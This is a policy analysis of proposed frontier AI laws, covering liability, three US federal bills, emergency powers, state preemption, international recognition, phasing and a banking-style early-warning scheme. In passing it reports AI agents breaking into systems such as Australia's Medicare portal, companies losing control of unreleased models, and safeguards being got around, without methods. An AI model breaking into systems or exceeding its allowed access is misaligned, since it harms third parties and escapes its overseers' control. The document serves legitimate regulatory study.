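Liability compensates victims and grows with the damage, unlike a fine, which goes to the state and is capped. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules cover software, including AI. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use these rules after a break-in.

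The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would close part of that gap. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision closely fits the incidents of 2026. It would help victims most if they only had to show that the developer's agent did the damage, because proving carelessness requires the developer's training logs and experts to interpret them.

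In its proposal for a federal law, OpenAI says legislation should not give developers "blanket" protection from liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part of that proposal to define. It argues that liability would create consequences for failing to meet the other duties, but that OpenAI offers only a principle, which someone still has to turn into a workable standard.

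By contrast, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed independent verification organisation only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of pandemic vaccines. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion because of a verifier's careless work could recover nothing from the verifier, whose main penalty would be losing its licence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single claim could exceed everything they ever earned from it. But a cap on damages would have limited that risk while still giving verifiers some reason to be careful.

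Liability also deters less once the potential damage exceeds what the company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion risks the same $50 billion whether its model does $50 billion of damage or $500 billion. US nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and an AI law could require the same of developers. Insurers would have to set premiums with almost no record of past losses.

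### Three federal bills

None of the three bills is law. Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

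| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New office in Commerce, under an Under Secretary for AI Security in the July text | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce, with rule-setting powers for CAISI |
| Who examines models or developers | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
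| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Approval needed for release | Models must meet standards that the government sets |
| Power to block | Emergency orders in the July text | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release, and can halt work in an emergency |

Hashim and colleagues, whose comparison supplies most of this table, call the SAFE draft the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a stated level of human oversight. They think these powers would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No other bill would give the government as much control over a company's internal research. The draft would also have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters for agents like the one in the Medicare breach.

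The July FRONTIER text sets out its emergency power in the most detail, and drafters elsewhere could borrow from it. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sequence would run like this:

1. The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
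2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has another 30 days to decide. The secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew the final order only with a new finding on the facts at that time.

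A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to

45 + 90 = 135 days

before the secretary had to justify the order afresh. Courts could not normally review the provisional order until a final one existed, so the first 45 days depend heavily on the secretary's good faith. The secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary, the official most likely to have technical staff, but could overrule that advice.

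The order would cover fine-tuned copies of the blocked model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't evade it by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under another name. The order could also be partial, for instance by letting a hospital keep using the model while the developer disconnects it from the open internet.

Two other parts of the July text are weaker. The text would treat risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A product that earns billions will rarely fail that test. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If efficient training let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's disclosures suggest, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

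FRONTIER and SAFE also differ in timing. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules, and developers' frameworks and audits would be due after a year. Under SAFE, the power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other duties would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, those duties would begin in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay SAFE's biggest problem. The emergency power reduces the danger, but an official who had to use it before the evaluators started work would have little information beyond what the company reported.

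### What campaigners, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

In the September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for binding standards set by the government. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal use and release. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo also signed. The signatories pointed to the summer's incidents and to whistleblowers' accounts, and said that companies had not been fully open about loss of control over unreleased models. They concluded that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

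The letter's signatories do not ask for a licence, which would require a developer to satisfy the government before releasing a model. Binding standards would make it unlawful to release a model that fails them, but the government might have to prove the failure afterwards. The signatories could therefore support either SAFE or a version of MONITOR with strong standards, but would find the revised FRONTIER Act too weak on this point.

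In its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI asked Congress to establish CAISI in law, have its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, and give it faster hiring and classified computing. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model, and the developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

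OpenAI's reasons deserve some weight. A new agency that takes on too much will do it badly, and the company argues that evaluation needs many sources of expertise, not a single gatekeeper. Publishing the findings would put pressure on a developer that cares about its reputation. But the developer would make the final decision even if CAISI found that a model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI wrote this before the summer's incidents. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, OpenAI urged congressional offices on 9 September to "act now" on foundational safety legislation, while also promoting industry-led standards.

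Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, but only through a court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge, who would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

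Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collects the objections. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that, under the draft, the judge would weigh the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators, who could certify themselves, to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new Act of Congress. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

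The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic fears government enforcement against the company more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. That may be unfair to the argument for having judges decide. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways round their safeguards. A company in that position has good reason to want a decision from someone outside the administration. Federal courts can also issue temporary orders within a day, so going to court need not be slow.

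But the critics are right about the standard of proof. An agency will lose cases it ought to win if it must prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge who has no technical staff and gives it no deference. A better compromise would let the regulator's order take effect immediately but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge confirmed it. The judge would be instructed to consider the harm on both sides. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the draft's language on state law, which was "not precise enough", and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

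### Approval before release

The US government's informal approval of new models has already delayed at least one broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank says this formalised government approval. That slightly overstates it, because the company had no published test to pass, no deadline to rely on and no right of appeal.

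A statute could supply all of these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that combines a duty of care with a power to block. An approval requirement goes further than a power to block because the developer may not release the model until an official has agreed. Approval is most valuable for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. It also puts the burden of producing evidence on the developer, which has most of it.

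Delay is the most common complaint. It can occur even when an agency seems to have ample capacity for the year, because submissions may arrive together. An agency with three testing teams, each of which needs four weeks per model, can test 36 models in a 48-week working year. But if five developers each submit a model in the same week, two of the models have to wait until day 28 for a team. Under a 30-day deadline with automatic release, as OpenAI's approach would allow, those two would be released after two days of testing. Developers could even time their submissions to cause this.

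American drug law similarly once let a new drug go on sale automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration objected in time. From 1960 an examiner, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted a 60-day clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. An AI regulator should not have to depend on one official's persistence to get enough time for a review. The law could instead allow one extension, with published reasons, and charge developers fees to pay for more testers.

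Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because officials who approve models need experts, and most of the experts work for developers or hope to. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it. Licensing can also protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to wait for approval, and it gives a government a way to punish a company it dislikes. Informal approval already carries most of these risks, and people are less likely to notice them. Published tests and written decisions would at least let outsiders see whether the agency treats two similar models differently.

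There is therefore a good case for requiring approval for the few models above a high capability tier, but a weak one for requiring it for every update to every frontier model. The case also depends on how many staff the regulator has. A regulator with 20 people would probably delay everything or approve everything. Until it has more staff, it can protect the public better with the right to test any model and the power to issue emergency orders that take effect the same day.

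## Fitting national rules to state and foreign law

By January 2027, a large American developer will have safety duties for the same model under California, New York and European Union law, and Illinois will also require an audit a year later. Drafters of a new national law must decide which state duties will remain in force and which foreign documents and tests their regulator will accept. If their country has no frontier developer, they must also work out what they can require of a company that trains its models abroad.

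### Floors, ceilings and full preemption

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can choose how much state law to displace. A *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed. A *ceiling* lets states keep their own rules only up to the federal level. *Full preemption* bars states from having any rules on the subject, even ones identical to the federal law.

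Illinois will require a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. Congress could require an audit every two years, or pass a frontier AI law that does not mention audits.

| | Federal law requires an audit every two years | Federal law has no audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Illinois keeps its yearly audit | Illinois keeps its yearly audit |
| Ceiling | Illinois can require an audit every two years and enforce it | Illinois can require no audit |
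| Full preemption | Only federal law requires the audit | Nobody requires an audit |

A ceiling still lets the Illinois attorney general sue when the federal regulator is short of staff or unwilling to act.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal safety rules to replace them, which is close to the bottom right-hand cell. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Center for American Progress (2025) prefers the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a federal baseline and lets states do more. The Act does this for factories and power plants. For new cars, it bars states from setting emission standards but lets California apply for waivers and other states copy California. An AI law could also use the arrangement for cars, so that companies face at most two sets of rules.

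Other federations have to make the same choice. Under the EU's AI Act, member states generally cannot add their own restrictions on matters the Act covers unless it allows them to. In Australia, federal law prevails over inconsistent state law, so the government's bill should say whether it leaves room for state rules.

### The case for one national rule

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposes that Congress make the common set of duties developed by California, New York and Illinois national law, add a role for the federal testing centre CAISI, and preempt state laws on the same risks. The company calls this "reverse federalism". States could still experiment with other subjects, such as youth protection and electricity policy.

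Representatives Obernolte and Trahan made a similar case for their June draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes their argument that the risks "don't stop at state lines", because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50.

Supporters also point to the cost of complying with a patchwork of laws. That cost is modest while states copy one another. Suppose a developer spends $100,000 a year adapting its documents for each extra state, and all 49 other states pass a law like California's. The bill comes to

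49 × $100,000 = $4.9 million,

or about 1% of revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties. Conflicting laws would be much worse. If one state required a company to publish a test result and another required it to keep the result secret, it could not comply with both at any price. No state has done this to frontier developers so far. Even similar laws can be hard to follow, though. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents at 72 hours, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it at 15 days in most cases.

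A better argument is that a federal agency would be more competent than the states at overseeing auditors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) points out that the Illinois law calls for audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't expressly empower any official to define them, so auditors could compete on leniency there too. A federal agency could license auditors and set minimum requirements, with far more staff and experience than any state has. This is an excellent reason for Congress to pass a law, but it could do so without cancelling the state laws.

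### The case for keeping stronger state laws

States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. Bullock therefore worries that broad preemption would lock in a framework designed for 2026 while models keep improving. In their September letter, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for a strong federal floor and warned against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

Timing is another problem. Congress can abolish a state duty in a day, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that this could happen before the federal replacement is ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same objection to the July version of the FRONTIER Act, under which preemption would begin immediately. A drafter can close this gap by tying each state duty to its replacement. An invented clause might read:

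> A State may enforce its own external audit requirement for developers until the first day on which this Act requires developers to obtain an audit.

A preemption clause can also displace laws that its drafters did not intend to displace. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock found no existing preemption statute with that phrase, but expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect rather than its stated subject. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court held that federal law on slaughterhouses displaced a California ban on selling meat from pigs too sick or injured to walk, because the ban in effect regulated the slaughterhouses themselves. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be displaced if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks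 the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

The federal proposals have changed direction within a few months.

| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Blocks laws "specifically regulating" model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Blocks new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, with no end date |
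| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Overrides state AI laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | Stronger state laws stand |

The July wording comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and Stan reported the September draft. Hashim and colleagues call the latest position a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". In the same statement, its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, welcomes the room it leaves for Utah's own safeguards.

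According to CSIS, a White House executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and raised the possibility of restricting federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal state statutes, so the task force has to persuade judges to block them.

Congress should probably start with a floor, since nobody yet knows whether a federal regulator would work. If a bill cannot pass without some preemption, Bullock's compromise is reasonable. Congress would displace only the state duties for which it enacts a real equivalent. For example, it would displace a state audit requirement only if it enacted a comparable federal one.

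### One file for several regulators

A company can reduce the cost of overlapping laws by using most of the same documents to comply with each. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. CSIS says this is because the same companies, experts and campaigners worked on many of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired one of the EU code's working groups.

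The details match less well. The table lines up a California file with the EU code.

| Part of the file | California | EU code | Can the company reuse its California text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons, loss of control, unsupervised attacks and crimes | These and harmful manipulation, plus any other systemic risk of the model | Partly |
| Capability tiers | The thresholds the company uses | Measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached | Partly |
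| Acceptable risk | No reasons needed | Reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | No |
| Security of weights | A description | A goal and listed measures | Partly |
| Governance | A description | Four assigned roles | Mostly |
| Outside evaluators | A statement of how far the company used them | Required, with two exceptions | Only if the company used them |
| Internal use | Regular summaries for the state | Part of the general duty to assess and limit risk | The analysis, but not the summaries |
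| Who reads it | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, almost unredacted | Yes, with different redactions |

CSIS gives the two exceptions for outside evaluators: the model is similar to one already considered safe, or the company cannot find suitable experts.

The document a developer writes for the EU would meet most of California's requirements. But if the developer also published it as its California framework, every promise in it that goes beyond California's requirements could become enforceable there too. The developer's lawyers will therefore prefer to write two documents. A national law could remove the problem by letting a developer file a document written for another regulator, with an index showing where it meets each local duty, and by stating that only the indexed passages are binding. Filings in every country would share the same test results and security records, with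 a short annex for each country's other requirements.

OpenAI has asked for audit standards that work across jurisdictions, which would save more, since an audit costs far more than a document. For incident reports, California's SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by following those rules.

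### Recognising another country's decision

Under *mutual recognition*, two governments agree to accept each other's assessments. Each can accept only the other's evidence and draw its own conclusion, or accept the other's conclusion too.

Suppose three countries require 20, 100 and 200 hours of expert testing before release. If each accepts the others' approvals, the developer of the hacking model will apply in the 20-hour country and sell in all three. The other two have in effect lowered their standard to 20 hours without a vote. The lenient country also has a reason to stay lenient, because leniency attracts applications and perhaps offices and jobs. PIP breast implants reached patients this way, since approval from a single German body opened the whole EU market to them.

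If the countries accept each other's evidence but not each other's verdicts, the developer still avoids repeating work. The country that requires 200 hours accepts the logs of the first 20, asks for 180 more, and applies its own acceptance criterion to the results. This is slower than accepting another country's verdict, but much safer while countries disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Governments that want to recognise one another's regulatory decisions can agree on a minimum standard, inspect one another's regulators and keep the right to suspend recognition. Aviation shows why they need the right to suspend. Foreign authorities had largely relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the EU's aviation agency reviewed the design itself before letting the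 aircraft fly again.

### Countries without a frontier developer

A government can regulate a foreign developer by setting conditions for selling in its country. It might require the developer to name a local representative, hand over the safety framework it files elsewhere, and report incidents that affect the country. The EU already requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative.

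These conditions should apply to the company rather than only to the models it sells. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere. But Australia could let OpenAI sell other products to Australians only if it reports what its unreleased agents do to Australian systems.

The size of a country's market limits what it can demand of developers. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in a country, including $40 million in profit. It will accept a reporting duty that costs $2 million. If the country demands a three-month delay that would cost $60 million, the developer would do better to leave, and local hospitals and firms would lose the model. It would be much harder for the developer to leave ten such countries with identical conditions. Foreign governments may also retaliate. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital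 rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

A country can save money by relying on another government's tests, though it needs an agreement that lets the foreign institute share them. Those tests may miss local dangers. For example, a filter that blocks a request in English may let the same request through in a language with little training data. Countries can fill some of these gaps by testing models together. In 2025, members of the international network of AI safety institutes jointly tested open models in ten languages, and each country contributed speakers and knowledge that the others lacked.

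Governments could also act through procurement. OpenAI suggests that US agencies stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A government with no laboratory could adopt the same rule and list the foreign institutes whose evaluations it accepts.

Canada has an AI developer, Cohere, but it is not one of the leaders. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Stevenson argues in the opinion piece *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that the country should now help existing rulebooks work together instead of writing another. This is good advice for documents and tests but less so for incidents, because a country that relies entirely on foreign law may have no right to be told about an attack on its own hospitals.

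### How often regulation has delayed models

Governments often fear that strict rules will keep the best models out of their country. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tested this in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, GovAI checked whether the EU and the UK got the model later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

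| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to the top-ranked model of the time | One case: 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

There were 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both markets. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 of them, or 82%. Since 375 releases in two markets give 750 chances for a delay, regulation was the main cause in

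56 / 750 = 7.5%

of them. Nine other cases had causes such as a shortage of computing power.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data and for models that handle images, sound or video. The UK has broadly similar data protection law but fewer delays, which GovAI attributes to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance there on how the law applies to language models. Figueiredo (2026) stresses the same finding in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk" of such delays.

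The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any releases. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The study therefore cannot show whether enforceable frontier safety duties cause delays. Its judgements about causes also rest on public sources, and a company that launches late may have an incentive to blame a regulator. The comparison also misses models that a company delayed everywhere because of one country's law, and the percentages count minor and flagship releases equally.

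Even so, drafters can learn from the pattern, because unclear rules seem to have caused much of the delay. Delays became rarer as regulators explained what the law required, though GovAI notes that the companies were also maturing. GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that reached the EU or the UK late. It cites the US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and concludes that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation is.

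### Free speech, trade secrets and trade rules

The US Constitution protects companies from some laws that force them to speak. A 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, makes it fairly easy for a government to require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. Companies have more protection against being forced to express opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, holding that the law probably compelled them to take positions on controversial subjects.

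A developer could try the same argument against a duty to describe catastrophic risk, but its success may depend on how the duty is worded. A duty to publish "the developer's view of the dangers its model poses to society" is more open to challenge than a duty to publish which hacking tests the developer ran, on which version and with what results, because those are mostly facts. The developer's reasons for accepting a risk fall between the two, so a cautious drafter would require developers to give them to the regulator in confidence and publish only the test results. Requiring approval before release raises a harder question for open-weight models, because US courts have treated source code as speech but have not settled whether model weights are also speech.

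The Constitution also restricts state laws that burden trade between states, but this limit may be looser than companies hope. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

A regulator can usually see trade secrets, but publishing them can be expensive. In a 1984 case about pesticide data Monsanto had given the US government, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to protect, but not for disclosing data the company had submitted knowing it could be made public. A statute should therefore state from the start what the regulator may publish. Litigation is likely even then. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that it compelled speech and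 took trade secrets.

Trade agreements matter most to countries that import AI models. These agreements generally forbid treating foreign companies worse than local ones, so a threshold written to catch only American developers could breach them. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of sale, but lets a regulator ask for it in a specific investigation. The Pacific trade agreement that Australia belongs to has a similar ban for mass-market software. It is unclear whether "source code" includes a model's weights. A country can lower the risk of breaking these rules by testing the model through an interface and asking for code only when investigating a particular problem.

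### Proposals for a global agreement

International rules would solve some of these problems, but governments have agreed on very little. The EU renewed its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will be easier to persuade and is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said talks with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Congress can pass compatible laws, but the president still conducts foreign policy.

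Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which The Future Society and other groups have asked EU leaders to support. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the banking crisis and which Mark Carney, Canada's Prime Minister since 2025, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators and monitors whether they carry out agreed reforms, but it cannot force a country to act. A similar board for AI could circulate incident warnings and compare national rules fairly soon, but each government would still need its own law to hold developers to account.

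## Phasing in and revising the rules

A frontier AI law needs a timetable for phasing in its duties. If Australia's Parliament passed all six duties in 2027 and started them on the same day, the regulator would receive safety frameworks before it had hired anyone to read them, and auditors would start work before companies had written down what to audit. The law also needs ways to be revised, because the models may be quite different by the time the last duty begins.

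### An order of introduction

Registration should come first. It takes little work, and it gives the regulator a list of developers and a person at each one to call at night. Developers also learn where to send notices. If OpenAI had already registered with an Australian regulator, it might not have sent its notice about the Medicare portal to an inbox for public tip-offs.

New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026 and gave large developers until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A new state office called DIGIT will oversee the developers. It will review their frameworks with help from a research centre at a state university, which has $55 million in donations and capital funding.

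Published frameworks come next, because they make incident reports more useful. If the developer of the hacking model reports that an agent broke into a supplier's system, the regulator can check the framework to see whether the company had promised to contain such agents. After a few months, auditors can use these reports to decide what to examine. The power to refuse a release comes last, because a regulator that blocks a model may have to defend the decision in court with evidence from audits and tests.

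The duty to report break-ins should start with registration, because a company needs only an address to report to. The regulator also needs an emergency power from the beginning, with orders that expire within weeks.

AEI argues that governments should start with mandated transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to begin with frameworks, but a government still has to decide how long to wait before adding the later stages.

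### The timetables side by side

| Law | Became law | First steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026: frameworks, model reports, incident reports, fines | January 2027: first yearly reports by state bodies |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027: registration, frameworks, incident reports, fines | None set |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2026 | January 2027: staff protections | January 2028: frameworks and yearly audits |
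| EU AI Act | August 2024 | August 2025: duties on general-purpose models | August 2026: enforcement; August 2027: deadline for models on sale before the duties began |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Not law | Almost at once: power to halt a model | After 18 months: most other duties |

California gave developers three months to prepare. In the EU, the Commission gained the power to fine developers two years after the Act. For half of that time the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them, which let companies and officials work out what compliance meant without involving lawyers at every step. The drawback was that the Commission could not enforce the duties if a serious incident occurred in that period. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, 12 days before the Commission gained its powers.

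Eighteen months is a long time in this industry. From July 2024 to December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least 15 leading models, leaving out smaller versions:

- OpenAI: o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Pro, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro

If the SAFE draft had become law at the start of that period, all 15 would have come out before most of its duties applied. A legislator could shorten the delay for the companies that need it least. Developers that already file frameworks in California or the EU could have three months to comply, and newcomers could have a year.

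### Changing the rules without a new statute

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. One weakness of this review is that the legislature still has to pass a bill to make any change. Another is that it omits the definition that caused the most trouble in 2026, that of a critical safety incident. A review clause should cover the whole law, since nobody can predict which part will fail.

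A *delegated threshold* is one that officials can change themselves. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have included one. A California State Assembly committee paper describes amendments that would have let a new state division redefine the covered models from 2027, with third-party audits following in 2028. In the EU, the Commission can already amend the 10^25 threshold.

Yearly reviews can still come too late, so a statute can also list events that trigger one. An invented clause might read:

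> The regulator must review the coverage threshold within 30 days of learning that a model below the threshold matches the best model that was above it a year earlier.

Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute might well have triggered such a review.

An *expiry date* forces the legislature to review a law, but it can also end a law that nearly everyone supports. In July 2023 the US House voted 409–1 to renew the programme that protects chemical plants from terrorists. The Senate did not act in time, and inspectors lost their powers. A safer expiry clause would end only the regulator's most intrusive powers and leave the basic duties in place.

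### Who controls the regulator

Delegation moves important decisions away from elected representatives. An official could lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations by changing one digit. At a hypothetical price of $1.40 per 10^18 operations, the law would then cover anyone who spent $1.4 million on a training run. An official could also raise the threshold to spare a company with friends in government. Voters could not remove that official, and few would notice the change.

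This objection is strong against an open-ended power but weaker against a limited one, because legislators don't keep control by fixing the threshold in statute either. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models fall below the threshold without legislators ever voting to exempt them.

The statute can state the purpose of the threshold and the range within which officials may move it. It can require them to consult, publish their evidence and give reasons that a court can review. The legislature can also keep a veto. The European Parliament or the Council can block a change to the EU threshold within three months, and either can revoke the power to make such changes. In Australia, either house of Parliament can disallow most regulations. The US Congress can't block changes as easily, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress must pass a new law to overturn an official's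 decision, and the president can veto that law. American drafters should therefore rely more on narrow limits, and could make each change lapse after a year or two unless Congress confirms it.

### An early-warning system borrowed from banking

Safeguards could also tighten automatically as risk grows. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (July 2026) adapts this idea from the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis and proposes a system for the models that developers use internally. Before the crisis, supervisors focused on individual banks and missed the danger building up across all of them. Mehta sees the same weakness in reviewing AI models one at a time.

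One half of the system handles warnings. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse. Officials would sort the reports and pass them to standing groups of experts on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have agreed in advance what to do, such as isolating a network. The officials would also look for patterns that no single company can see, such as one trick that gets around two developers' safeguards.

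The other half sets how strong the safeguards must be, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. It relies on three scores. *Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A runs from 0 to 1 and compares the model's freedom to act with that of the most autonomous system in the industry. R does the same for the number of systems and users the model can affect. With invented figures, a company's research agent might score

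(2 × 10^26) × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^25.

If the company cut the agent off from most of its network, R might fall to 0.05 and the score to 8 × 10^24.

A second score counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by fully independent testers who can examine the model's internals count as 100. If the same testers can only use the model as customers do, 300 hours count as

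300 × 0.2 = 60.

A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Models with poor scores would need more testing, more audits and tighter isolation. Requirements would also rise for every developer when models across the industry improved unusually fast.

The formula is flawed because A and R are relative. If every company doubled its agents' freedom in the same month, no value of A would change, and the main index of an industry-wide surge might not move. Mehta adds benchmark results to that index, which should help.

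Companies could also game the scores, as banks did with their own estimates of risk. Banking regulators responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own model can no longer cut its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard calculation gives. Mehta suggests a similar floor for AI.

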